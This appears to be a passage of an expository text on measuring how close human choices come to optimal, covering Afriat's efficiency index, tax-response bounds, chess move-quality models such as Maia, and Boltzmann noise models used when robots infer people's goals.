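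Afriat proved in 1967 that a person's choices satisfy GARP exactly when they maximise some utility function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats the theorem as a form of IRL, since it recovers a utility function from behaviour. Real purchases very often violate the axiom, according to the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), so economists need to know how serious the violations are.

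Suppose a person spends 100 on bundle 1 one week, when bundle 2 would have cost 90. The next week, at different prices, the same person spends 100 on bundle 2, when bundle 1 would have cost 95. The first choice implies a preference for bundle 1 over bundle 2, and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits both choices.

To calculate the index, we shrink every budget to a share e before comparing bundles. A choice then reveals a preference only over bundles that cost no more than e times what the person spent. At e = 0.94, the first choice still reveals a preference for bundle 1, because 90 is less than 94. The second choice no longer reveals anything about bundle 1, because 95 is more than 94, so the contradiction disappears. The contradiction remains at any e of 0.95 or above. The index is the upper limit of the values that remove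 it, which is 0.95. Budgets don't have to shrink to 0.90, because removing one of the two comparisons is enough and the second takes less shrinking to remove.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give an equivalent test that shows where the utility function comes from. The observer looks for a utility level φ for each bundle and a positive value of money λ for each week. In the example they must satisfy

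φ₂ ≤ φ₁ + λ₁ (90 − 100e)

φ₁ ≤ φ₂ + λ₂ (95 − 100e).

At e = 0.94, the numbers φ₁ = 4, φ₂ = 0, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 4 work. At e = 0.95 or above, the first line requires bundle 2 to be worse than bundle 1 and the second requires it to be at least as good, so there is no solution. With more choices, a computer tests successive values of e, halving the range each time.

The observer doesn't have to specify what the person wants, only assume that their utility function is continuous and increases with the amount of each good. The calculation in effect picks the function that makes the person's choices look best. As Polisson and Quah explain, an index of 0.95 means that under some such function, the person could not have saved materially more than 5% on any purchase without losing utility. Under every such function, the person could have saved very nearly 5%, or more, on at least one purchase without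 losing utility.

The index also needs no baseline, because it is calculated only from prices and spending. But it reflects the worst contradiction in the data, while an optimality fraction reflects the average result. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also points out a small technical flaw in the index, which can equal 1 even when GARP fails. This would happen in the example if bundle 1 had cost exactly 100 in the second week.

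### Consistency and wealth in Dutch households

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, calculated the index for 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person completed 25 rounds online, dividing points between two accounts at an exchange rate the computer drew at random each round. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of its two accounts, with equal chances, and paid a quarter of a euro for every point in that account. An even split was safe, while putting more than half the points in the account with the better rate raised both the average payment and the risk.

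The index averaged 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's contradictions. Silverman (2015), one of the experimenters, reports a median of 0.93. About 45% of people scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian had suggested for near-rational behaviour, and 23% never contradicted themselves. People under 35 averaged 0.920, and people 65 or over averaged 0.843. People with higher incomes or more education also scored somewhat higher.

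Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth. Their main calculation covered 517 households and used the score of whoever managed the family's finances. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure. Other versions of the calculation gave between 15% and 19%. Controlling for the household's income from earlier years barely changed the result, so it is less likely that the score merely reflects past earnings.

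The link between good decisions and wealth is suggestive, but the estimate is imprecise. The relationship was no longer significant at the 5% level when wealth was measured in euros instead of logarithms. The data also can't show whether good decisions lead to wealth or the reverse, since wealthier people may have had more practice at this kind of choice. Home ownership is one plausible route from good decisions to wealth. An early version of the study found that high scorers were more likely to own their homes, which the Dutch tax system favoured.

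A perfect score doesn't guarantee a sensible goal. Someone who puts every point into the first account in every round scores 1, because this maximises the points in that account. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever the first is more expensive, putting everything into the second gives the same chance of a larger payment. To catch such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and calculated the index again. A person who cares only about the money should treat the accounts alike, so their score should fall little. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

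The drop of 0.148 comes entirely from assuming something about the goal. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) tests such assumptions more systematically for choices under uncertainty, by checking whether the choices fit narrower classes of utility function, such as expected utility. The index for a narrower class can't be higher than for a broader one, because it has fewer functions to choose from. *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency* (2025) builds a similar index for choices over time and splits it into a part that measures violations of GARP and a part that measures inconsistency over time, such as planning to wait for a larger reward and then taking the smaller one when it becomes available.

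### Could random choices score as well?

A high index is evidence of careful choice only if a careless person would have scored lower. Two choices can contradict each other only if each bundle was affordable when the person bought the other, which requires budget lines that cross. If a shopper gets richer each year while relative prices hardly change, every later budget contains the earlier ones, and the shopper could choose at random and still score 1. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that market data often have this weakness, and they drew their budget lines at random so that the lines would cross often.

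They also simulated 25,000 people who picked points on the budget lines at random. The simulated people averaged 0.659, and all of them violated GARP. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. This is a convincing reply for this experiment, but it also shows that the index gives random choice a score well above zero. If random choice counts as zero competence, the real participants' average falls from 0.881 to (0.881 − 0.659) / (1 − 0.659), or about 0.65.

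The problem is much worse for data on many goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, calculate what share of all possible choices satisfies GARP. In their two-budget example, the share is 82% with two goods and 95% with three. They prove that for any fixed number of observations, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, as long as prices keep varying across goods.

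An example with two goods shows why. Suppose one good doubles in price between two periods, the other halves, and the budget stays the same. If the person splits spending evenly in the first period, that basket would cost 1.25 times the budget at the second period's prices (½ × 2 + ½ × ½). By the same calculation, an evenly split basket from the second period would cost 1.25 times the budget at the first period's prices. Neither basket was affordable when the person bought the other, so the choices can't contradict each other. A contradiction requires baskets weighted towards particular goods. Random spending over hundreds of goods is almost always close to evenly spread, so random shoppers almost never contradict themselves. Crawford and Tian find that better experimental designs can slow this loss of information but don't stop it.

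If the index measures a general skill, the same people should score well in different settings. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They calculated one index from each customer's purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months and another from 22 choices in a task like the Dutch one. The two scores were uncorrelated, and three alternative measures of consistency gave the same result. Another 302 customers did three experimental tasks, involving risk, sharing and food, and their scores across these tasks were moderately correlated.

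Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills instead of one. The supermarket score may also be a poor measure of skill. Seasons, discounts and the time of day all affected it, and the index can't separate mistakes from changes in goals, such as a family wanting more stew in winter. Either way, the study is a reason not to assume that an efficiency score from one task applies to another.

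### One lapse can set the score

Applied studies often describe an index of 0.8 as wasting 20% of one's income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste requires a standard of welfare that the person could have reached for less, and no utility function fits the choices exactly enough to provide one. Waste could instead be measured by how much the person would have saved by buying each bundle in the week when it was cheaper. In the example with two bundles, this would have cost 95 + 90 = 185 instead of 200, a saving of 7.5%, whereas the index of 0.95 would be read as 5% waste. In Echenique's own example, with an index of 0.8, the same exchange saves 35%. Echenique recommends Polisson and Quah's more careful wording, which avoids this problem.

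A more damaging objection is that the index can give the same score to people who differ greatly in consistency. Echenique describes two shoppers who each have two sets of tastes, one favouring the first of two goods and the other the second. One shopper follows the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while the other switches every period. Both score 0.8, because a single contradiction is enough to set the score and repeating it has no effect. In another example, with four goods, the person whose tastes swing further gets the higher score.

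An alternative measure, the Houtman–Maks index, is the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with one another. It separates the two shoppers clearly, at 0.9 and 0.5, but it ignores how much money each contradiction involves and is harder to calculate. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that for several such alternatives, the computing time of every known algorithm can explode as the number of choices grows. Afriat's index remains the most common measure largely because it is easy to compute.

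### Softmax noise and risk aversion

A noise model of the same kind of data begins with a formula for utility. The observer adds Boltzmann noise to it and estimates the person's tastes and β together. For choices between gambles, a common formula is

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r),

where x is an amount of money and r measures risk aversion. (At r = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of x.) A person with r = 0 cares only about the average payment, and a higher r means a stronger preference for safety.

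Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that, above some level of risk aversion, a model built with this standard method can wrongly predict that a more risk-averse person is more likely to gamble. One example is the choice between 5 for certain and a coin toss that pays 10 or 2, with β fixed at 20.

| Risk aversion, r | Sure payment worth as much as the gamble | Predicted chance of gambling |
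|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.24 | 89% |
| 1 | 4.47 | 10% |
| 2 | 3.33 | 12% |
| 3 | 2.77 | 29% |
| 5 | 2.38 | 46% |

The person with r = 5 dislikes the gamble most, yet the model predicts that they take it almost half the time. This happens because raising r also changes the unit of utility. At r = 5, the sure payment beats the gamble by only 0.007 units of utility, compared with 0.11 at r = 1, so a fixed β makes the two choices almost equally likely. Measured in money, the mistake is much larger at r = 5, where the person gives up 5 for a gamble worth 2.38 to them, than at r = 1, where the gamble is worth 4.47.

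This also makes r hard to estimate. In the example, people with r = 0.75 and r = 3 both gamble a little under 30% of the time, so an observer who sees only this choice can't tell them apart, even knowing β. Apesteguia and Ballester warn that such models may produce biased estimates of people's preferences.

Their alternative is to make the preference itself random, so that the person draws a slightly different r for each choice. The gamble above is attractive only when r is below about 0.65, and someone whose r is generally higher will draw such a low value less often. Apesteguia, Ballester and a co-author (2024) developed a model of this kind that covers preferences about both risk and time. However, no value of r makes a person prefer an option that is worse in every respect, so without some further source of error the model rules out the mistakes found in the Dutch data with the mirror-image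 test.

### Why large errors can cost so little

Afriat's index measures how much money people lose by choosing badly, without assuming what their goal is. Economists who study saving and work usually do assume a goal, and they often find that behaviour can differ a great deal from the optimum before the loss becomes noticeable.

According to the standard theory of saving, people estimate their lifetime resources and keep their spending steady, saving in good times and borrowing in bad. Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, calculated what a consumer would lose by instead spending exactly their income in every period. In the settings used in popular tests of the theory, the loss was typically less than 10 cents to $1 per quarter. The tests could therefore reject the theory because of behaviour that cost people almost nothing. Cochrane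 proposed treating the range of behaviour with trivial costs as the theory's "economic standard errors".

Saving may still be important to individuals, because the figure comes from tests on national data, and national income fluctuates much less than the income of someone who may lose a job. The loss grows with the square of the error, so fluctuations ten times as large would produce a loss about a hundred times as large.

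The square comes from the shape of utility near its maximum. If x\* is the best choice, then for a nearby choice x,

u(x) ≈ u(x\*) + u′(x\*)(x − x\*) + ½ u″(x\*)(x − x\*)².

At the maximum of a smooth function the slope u′(x\*) is zero, so the middle term vanishes and only the squared term remains. Economists call such a loss second-order. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter, so a person who will accept only a quarter as much loss can still make errors half as large.

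Chetty (2009), in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, turned this into a way of inferring preferences from imperfect behaviour. An elasticity is the percentage by which behaviour changes when a price changes by 1%. If ε now stands for the elasticity of a person who always chooses optimally, and d for the proportional gap between the actual and the best choice, then

loss as a share of spending ≈ d² / (2ε).

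A person who loses at most a share δ can therefore miss the best choice by up to √(2εδ) in either direction, where ε is the elasticity. If the elasticity is 1, a person who loses at most 1% can miss by 14%, and even one who loses at most 0.25% can miss by 7%.

### Bounds on how people respond to taxes

Chetty applied the method to a long dispute over how much more people work when an income tax cut raises their take-home pay per hour. Studies that followed individuals through tax reforms found small responses, with an average elasticity of about 0.15. The average was about 0.32 in comparisons between countries or between people on different wages, and 0.84 in studies of top earners.

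Chetty assumed that people may fail to adjust for any reason, such as inattention or the trouble of changing jobs, as long as they lose no more than about 1% of their after-tax earnings on average. Before a reform, people could be working too much by the maximum gap of √(2εδ), and after it too little by the same amount, or the reverse. The measured elasticity can therefore miss the true one by up to

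2√(2εδ) / (size of the price change),

where the size is the change in the logarithm of the price, or here of after-tax pay. This gives an upper and a lower bound on the true elasticity. With a tolerance of 1%, a measured elasticity of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.02 and 2.4 if after-tax pay changed by 20%. If it changed by 40%, the range narrows to between 0.05 and 0.85. One large reform is therefore worth more to the observer than several small ones.

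The United States tax reform of 1986 shows how little people can lose by not responding to a tax change. Assuming a true elasticity of 0.5, Chetty calculated that somebody earning $100,000 should have responded by earning another $13,000 a year, but would have gained only $1,000 a year after allowing for the extra effort. Most people who earned less than $100,000 would have lost under 1% of their after-tax earnings by ignoring the reform. Somebody earning $200,000 would have lost $4,500, or nearly 3%, and top earners were the ones whose behaviour visibly changed in the short run.

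No single study determines the elasticity precisely, but the true value has to fit all of them. If people tolerate losses of 1%, fifteen estimates from studies of hours and taxable income restrict it to between 0.28 and 0.54. If they tolerate losses of 5%, the range widens to between 0.15 and 1.23. Chetty also calculated the smallest tolerance at which a single elasticity could fit all fifteen estimates. It was 0.5%, and the only elasticity that then fits is 0.33, very close to the average from the cross-sectional comparisons.

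Small losses can explain why studies of individuals find weaker responses than comparisons between countries. They can also explain why few people adjust their income to sit exactly at the threshold of a higher tax bracket, though standard theory predicts that many should. But employment rises and falls over the business cycle by more than the estimates from individual data imply, even after allowing for such losses. Chetty also attributes much of the large response among top earners to changes in how they report income, and leaves studies of them out of the preferred bounds.

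The bounds depend on the assumptions that the theory is right apart from people's failure to optimise, that the same elasticity applies to everyone in all the studies, and that each study measured its own response without bias. Afriat's index requires none of these assumptions, but it can't be used to predict how a tax cut would affect working hours.

Unlike the choice of hours, the decision whether to work at all has no nearby alternatives, so someone who should take a job and doesn't loses the whole benefit of having it. For many US tax reforms, ignoring the change would have cost people making this decision 5% to 10% of their income. With an elasticity of 1 and a tolerated loss of 1%, the share of people in work can differ from the optimum by only about 1%, compared with 14% for hours. If people tolerate the same loss in both, an observer can therefore learn much more about preferences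 from all-or-nothing choices than from fine adjustments.

The horizon matters here too, because the $1,000 a worker loses each year by ignoring the 1986 reform adds up to $20,000 over twenty years. Changing jobs might be worth the trouble for twenty years' gain but not for one year's. Many people may therefore wait for a convenient moment to adjust, and a study that ends after three years won't record those later adjustments. The right tolerance also depends on the length of the period. Chetty notes that in a model with a fixed adjustment cost, that cost is twelve times as large a share of monthly spending as of yearly spending.

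A Boltzmann model can reproduce the size of these errors but not their effect on average hours. If the loss is d²/(2ε), the model gives each gap a probability proportional to exp(−βd²/(2ε)), which is a bell curve centred on the best choice, with an average loss of 1/(2β). With utility measured as a share of earnings, an average loss of 1% corresponds to β = 50, and the standard deviation of the gap is again 14% when the elasticity is 1. But people in a Boltzmann population err equally in both directions, so their errors cancel and average hours follow the optimum exactly. An observer would then take the measured elasticity of 0.15 to be the true one. Chetty's assumption allows everyone to err in the same direction, as they do when nobody notices a tax cut.

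The tax studies give some evidence that people's errors run in a common direction. Among the studies of hours and taxable income, the two with the largest tax changes also found the largest elasticities. One examined a year in which Iceland collected no income tax, and the other examined Sweden's 1991 tax reform. Inertia would produce this pattern, because people lose more by ignoring a large change than a small one, while errors that cancel out would give the same elasticity for both. The Swedish study is better evidence, because Iceland's single tax-free year also gave people a reason to move work into it from other years.

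## Chess: modelling the moves or adding up the losses

Good decisions are much easier to identify in chess than in choosing how many hours to work, where nobody can look up the best answer. Chess programs called engines play far better than any human and can put a value on every legal move. People also play over a million recorded games a day on the website Lichess alone. An observer can therefore fit a noise model to a player's moves, add up the value lost through that player's errors, and compare the two results.

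Chess engines evaluate positions in pawns or hundredths of a pawn (centipawns), so +1 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. They calculate this value by searching possible continuations to a fixed depth, counted in half-moves (one move by one player). The Elo rating, the usual measure of human skill, is based on game results instead. A good club player is rated about 1600, a master 2200 and a world champion 2800.

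### Predicting each move from its evaluation

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) tried to estimate players' ratings from the quality of their moves alone. They collected tournament games in which both players had ratings close to the same round number, such as 1600 or 2700, and used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 legal moves in each position.

Their model turns these evaluations into probabilities in three steps. It begins by rescaling the difference between the best move's value v₀ and another move's value vᵢ:

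δᵢ = ∫ dx / (1 + |x|), from vᵢ to v₀.

A drop from 0 to −1 counts as 0.69, but a drop from +3 to +2 counts as only 0.29. Regan and Haworth chose this scale because people's average errors, measured in pawns, grow steadily as one side gets further ahead.

Each move then receives a weight,

yᵢ = exp( −(δᵢ/s)ᶜ ),

where s is the player's sensitivity and c their consistency. A lower s makes every inferior move less likely, so strong players have a low s. A higher c makes moves that lose much more than s less likely, at the price of making very small slips slightly more likely.

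Finally, the probability of each move is a power of the best move's probability,

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ),

with p₀ set so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

The model would be a plain softmax with β = 1/s if δ were the unscaled difference, c were 1 and each pᵢ were p₀ multiplied by yᵢ. However, the fitted values of c are close to 0.5, and the model raises p₀ to a power instead of multiplying it. Using a power breaks Luce's axiom because the odds between two moves then depend on which other moves are available. For example, suppose an inferior move has a weight of one half. If the best move has a probability of 50%, both rules give the inferior move 25%. If several good alternatives reduce the best move's probability to 20%, softmax gives the inferior move 10% and Regan and Haworth's rule gives it 4%. Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, states that softmax "does not work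 for chess".

Maximum likelihood did not work for fitting s and c. In a softmax model, it makes the predicted average value equal the observed one. It does not guarantee this for the model with s and c, whose predictions were far from the players' actual error rates. A likely reason is that likelihood depends heavily on the few moves to which the model assigns a probability near zero.

Regan and Haworth matched percentiles instead. They lined up the moves in each position from best to worst along a scale from 0 to 1, giving each move a length equal to its predicted probability. If the model is right, people's moves should fall in the first 30% of the scale 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. They chose the values of s and c that brought the observed frequencies closest to these percentages.

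| Elo rating | s | c | Plays the engine's first choice: predicted / actual | Average scaled loss: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% / 56.3% | 0.056 / 0.056 |
| 2200 | 0.120 | 0.478 | 49.4% / 48.3% | 0.089 / 0.092 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0% / 42.9% | 0.133 / 0.137 |

The parameters follow the official ratings closely, apart from a small reversal between 1800 and 1900. For players with the same rating, they also barely change over time. Players rated 2600 had an s of 0.087 in the late 1970s and 0.089 in the late 2000s, which is good evidence against the common belief that ratings have inflated.

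These fits describe groups of players, with at least 5,000 positions for each rating. Estimates for individuals are much less certain. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first at the Montreal tournament in 1979, with 12 points each from 18 games. From the moves alone, Regan estimates Karpov's level as 2625 ± 155 and Tal's as 2730 ± 185. Karpov was better at choosing between nearly equal moves (sensitivity) and Tal made fewer large mistakes (consistency), a difference that a single β could not express.

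### Average loss per move

The simpler approach is to subtract the value of the move played from the value of the best move and average the differences. Guid and Bratko used it to rank fourteen world champions in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* (2006). They had the engine Crafty search 12 half-moves deep in more than 37,000 positions from championship matches. José Raúl Capablanca came first, with an average loss of 0.101 pawns per move, ahead of Vladimir Kramnik at 0.106 and Garry Kasparov, in fourth place, at 0.129. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first champion, came last at 0.230.

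Capablanca also had the easiest positions by Guid and Bratko's measure, while Steinitz and Tal had the hardest. To measure a position's difficulty, they had the engine search deeper and deeper, and each time its first choice changed, they added the gap in value between its best and second-best moves. When they calculated how each champion would do with the same mixture of easy and hard positions, Kramnik moved ahead of Capablanca, with an expected loss of 0.105 to Capablanca's 0.111.

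This correction is appropriate when the observer wants to compare how well people solve a given problem. But players partly choose their own positions, and steering towards ones they can handle is a skill that would raise their optimality fraction for the whole game.

Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the ranking measured how closely each champion played like Crafty, which was weaker than many of them. Other readers had also complained that Crafty was too weak to be used to judge champions, and Guid and Bratko answered them with an example. Suppose three players find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the engine finds it 70% of the time. If each position has ten equally tempting wrong moves, the players will appear to find the best move 63%, 57% and 50% of the time, which is too low but still ranks them correctly.

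The example assumes that the engine's mistakes are independent of the players' mistakes, so it doesn't answer Riis's objection that the engine misjudges some styles of play more than others. For example, Riis cites a crushing bishop move by Kasparov that Crafty, at the study's search depth, marked down by more than two pawns. A player who often found such moves would look worse than one who never tried them. Guid and Bratko have better evidence from the games themselves, where the difference between the two opponents' average losses correlated at 0.89 with the result. But two opponents in one game face similar positions, so this supports comparisons within a game more than comparisons between champions of different eras.

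### Converting pawns to expected score

A pawn matters less when the game is nearly decided, so Guid and Bratko ignored moves where the best move and the move played were both valued at more than two pawns in either player's favour. They noted that a winning player may sensibly choose a safe move over the best one, and that a losing player may choose a worse move that is harder to answer.

A more thorough solution is to convert evaluations into chances of winning before subtracting. Lichess uses the formula

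winning chance = 100% / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns)),

which it based on games between players rated around 2300. Someone who goes from +10 to +7 loses three pawns but only 4.6 percentage points. Someone who goes from 0 to −1 loses one pawn and 9.1 points. The average loss in pawns ranks the second player higher, and the average loss in winning chances ranks the first player higher.

The formula also suggests that smaller stakes aren't the only reason people make larger errors when they are ahead. A drop from +3 to +2 costs 7.5 points, only about a fifth less than a drop from 0 to −1. Regan and Haworth's scale, which they fitted to behaviour, shrinks the same drop by more than half. The comparison is rough because the two sources used different engines.

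*Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2023) measures loss in expected points, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, and adds it up over each game. In championship games, Magnus Carlsen lost an average of 0.41 expected points per game, Viswanathan Anand 0.40, Kasparov 0.52 and Steinitz 1.30. Ismail ranks players by their actual result minus this loss, which puts Carlsen, Anand and Kasparov at the top and Steinitz last again. Kasparov finishes above Capablanca, the reverse of Guid and Bratko's order. The change of units may explain the reversal, but so may the stronger engine and the inclusion of results.

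Steinitz's 1.30 can exceed the one point a game is worth because engine values assume a perfect opponent. A player can throw away a winning position, get it back when the opponent errs, and throw it away again, losing almost a whole point each time. The performance-difference identity, by which losses along the way add up to total regret and so can't exceed 1, therefore fails here. The sum of the losses is a useful count of errors, but it isn't the player's regret against the opponent they faced.

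Losses can also help predict match results. CNRS's *When artificial intelligence evaluates chess champions* describes how Jean-Marc Alliot used 26,000 games to estimate each champion's chance of making a mistake in each position, instead of a single average. Alliot then used these estimates to calculate the results of imaginary matches. For example, Friedel (2017), in *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, reports that Carlsen would beat Vasily Smyslov, champion in the 1950s, by 57 to 43.

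### One blunder or thirty-five slips

Suppose a position has only three legal moves, worth +0.5, +0.4 and −3 pawns. The second move is a slip that loses 0.1 pawns, and the third is a blunder that loses 3.5. Farah and Greg each face a hundred such positions. Farah finds the best move 99 times and blunders once. Greg finds it 65 times and slips 35 times. Each loses 3.5 pawns in total, an average of 0.035 per move.

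| | +0.5 | +0.4 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Greg | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Softmax fitted to either player | 65% | 35% | 1 in 4 billion |
| Regan and Haworth's model, rating 2600 | 65% | 35% | practically 0 |
| Regan and Haworth's model, rating 1600 | 62% | 38% | 1 in 3,000 |

The average loss is equally correct for both players but much less reliable for Farah. If her true blunder rate is 1%, the standard error of her average after a hundred positions is 0.035, as large as the average itself. Greg's is 0.005. Measured in winning chances, Farah loses 29.7 points from her one blunder and Greg loses 32 points in total from his slips, so Greg now ranks slightly lower.

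As with Anna and Ben, maximum likelihood gives both players the same β, here about 6.2 per pawn. The fitted model describes Greg well, but an observer who relied on it would be far too confident about Farah's average.

Lowering both s and c can bring Regan and Haworth's model closer to Farah's choices, because it makes all errors rare but large errors nearly as common as small ones. The model still can't reproduce her choices exactly, because it never makes a worse move more likely than a better one. The last two rows of the table show that, in the model, a gain of 1,000 rating points hardly changes the preference between the top two moves in this position but nearly eliminates the blunder.

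The near-zero risk for a stronger player seems too optimistic, since Guid and Bratko found that even world champions made errors of more than a pawn on 1% to 5% of their moves. One cause may be that the 2011 model uses only the deepest evaluation, so it treats a move that looks good until the sixth reply the same as one that loses a piece at once. Regan and Haworth proposed adding evaluations from shallower searches, and Regan's current model does this, with a third parameter related to how deeply a player thinks. Regan now fits the parameters so that the model's predictions of average loss and of agreement with the engine are correct on average, which means that modelling the moves includes adding up the losses.

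### When the best move is too hard to follow up

All these estimates count any move the engine rates below its first choice as an error. But Q\* assumes perfect play afterwards, while a person has to choose a move with their own imperfect later play in mind.

Suppose an attacking move gives an expected score of 0.9 if the player then finds five difficult moves, and 0.2 otherwise. A quiet alternative is worth 0.65 with perfect play and 0.6 with this player's actual play. If the player finds each difficult move 80% of the time, they complete the attack with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The attack is therefore worth 0.33 × 0.9 + 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.43 to them, and they are right to choose the quiet move. An observer using Q\* would compare 0.65 with 0.9 and record an error of 0.25. An observer who was also inferring the player's goals might mistake the choice for a preference for quiet positions.

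The attack becomes the better choice for someone who finds each difficult move about 90% of the time, so the right move depends on skill. The appropriate value is Q^π(s,a), the total utility expected from taking action a in situation s and then following one's own policy π. Ismail similarly distinguishes the machine-optimal move from the human-optimal one, which has the highest value according to the player's own expectations. Calculating Q^π requires a model of how the player will continue, which an engine doesn't supply. Lichess explains that Stockfish, the engine it uses, can assess whether a move is sound but not how hard it is to find.

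The opponent's skill matters too. Riis points out that in a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against perfect play, but the best move against a fallible opponent is the one most likely to lead that opponent into a mistake.

### Learning human errors from human games

We can also train a neural network to predict people's moves directly, rather than add noise to engine values. McIlroy-Young et al. (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine such networks, called Maia, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in a narrow rating range. The nine ranges run from 1100 to 1900.

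A weakened chess engine can lose as often as a human player without making the mistakes people make. In a comparison with Maia, versions of Stockfish that searched to a limited depth predicted people's moves 33% to 41% of the time. Versions of Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, reached at most 46%, even though they included early versions that played badly. Each Maia model was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from, and at that peak it predicted more than 50% of moves. The weakened engines showed no such match. Every version of Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest versions were generally the best at predicting even weak players.

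The result also counts against adding noise to engine values. The test checks whether a model's most likely move is the one the person played. A Boltzmann model's most likely move is always the engine's first choice, whatever β is, and the same is true of Regan and Haworth's model, so neither can predict more moves correctly than the engine, apart from ties. Maia does better partly because the most common human move in many positions isn't the engine's first choice. Some of these positions will offer equally good moves, but Maia also predicted large blunders better than Leela did.

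A separate network predicted whether a player was about to blunder, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg defined as losing at least 10 percentage points of winning chance. It was right 71.7% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. It was still right 67.7% of the time when given only the board, without ratings or clock times. Errors therefore depend heavily on the position, much as people's deviations in cooperative games follow consistent patterns.

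Later models have improved on these predictions. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It improved on the original most for errors and blunders, although bad moves remained harder to predict than good ones. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of moves on a test where Maia-2 predicts 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. Accuracy rose substantially when they gave it the previous seven positions as well as the current one. Under the rules of chess, almost all of that history is irrelevant to the best move, so the improvement suggests that people follow plans. Regan and Haworth had assumed that successive choices are independent, though they acknowledged that real players plan ahead.

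Skill also changes which mistakes people make. The original Maia models for ratings of 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in only 65% of positions, compared with up to 79% for models closer in rating. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), the rating given to Maia-2 changes how the network processes the same features of the board, before a final step that is identical for all ratings. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3 uses later layers at higher ratings, and compares this with evidence that human experts plan further ahead. The comparison is only suggestive, because a network can predict people's moves without reaching them as people do. A softmax model with a fixed set of values can't represent a change in how people rank moves, because β alters only how often they make mistakes.

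Maia doesn't eliminate randomness. Even the best version mispredicts more than 40% of moves, and players with the same rating often choose differently in the same position. Maia also depends on a huge record of people pursuing a known goal, which an observer doing IRL rarely has. Maia-3 could still help with the problem of follow-up, because it predicts both the next move and the result of a game between people of given ratings. Its predicted result after each legal move would give a rough estimate of that move's Q^π for a typical player at that level.

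## Robots and game partners: fitting a noise level to real people

Unlike the Maia networks, a robot helping someone in a kitchen may have to infer the person's goal from only a few demonstrations. Robotics researchers have mostly used the Boltzmann model for this, because it needs little more than a set of candidate rewards and a value for β. Experiments with real people have since tested how to choose β and whether a single value is enough.

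### Noise over actions and noise over routes

In a task with several steps, the Boltzmann formula can apply to each action separately or to the whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. If the noise is over actions, the probability of a demonstration is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of its actions. If the noise is over trajectories, the person in effect makes one large choice, and

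P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × total reward along the trajectory).

Suppose a person can walk round a table by four equally good routes. Three pass to the left and differ by a few centimetres, and one passes to the right. The trajectory model gives each route 25%, so it predicts that the person will go left 75% of the time. The action model predicts 50%, because left and right are equally good first moves, and then divides that 50% among the three left routes. To get 75% from a step-by-step model, we would have to replace Q\* with the soft value, which adds a bonus of (ln 3)/β to the left side because it has three routes.

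The action model can still have this problem. If the person chooses among four headings at the start, it also predicts 75%. Luce's axiom requires this, because adding near copies of one option must leave the ratios between the existing options' probabilities unchanged. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out the problem in 1960.

The trajectory model has another drawback when outcomes are partly random. Ghosal and colleagues note that a person who has to react to events along the way can't choose a whole trajectory in advance, so their model applies the noise to actions instead.

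### Counting similar routes once

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a correction for movements, which nearly always have many close neighbours. Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by the amount of similar competition it has:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × total reward) / (sum of its similarities to all trajectories, itself included).

If the three left-hand routes are identical, each has a total similarity of 3 and a weight of one third, so the predicted chance of going left returns to 50%. If each pair has a similarity of one half, each route's total is 2, and the predicted chance is 60%. The model calculates similarity from features such as a route's distance from an obstacle. It sets the scale for "similar" from the spread of the available routes, without using data from people, so it may group routes that people regard as different.

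To test the model, Bobu and colleagues asked people online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. Forty people saw one good route on each side, and 47.5% of them took one we'll call route A. Another 37 people saw route A on one side and three similar routes on the other. The Boltzmann model predicted that route A's share would fall to 23%, while LESS predicted no change. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

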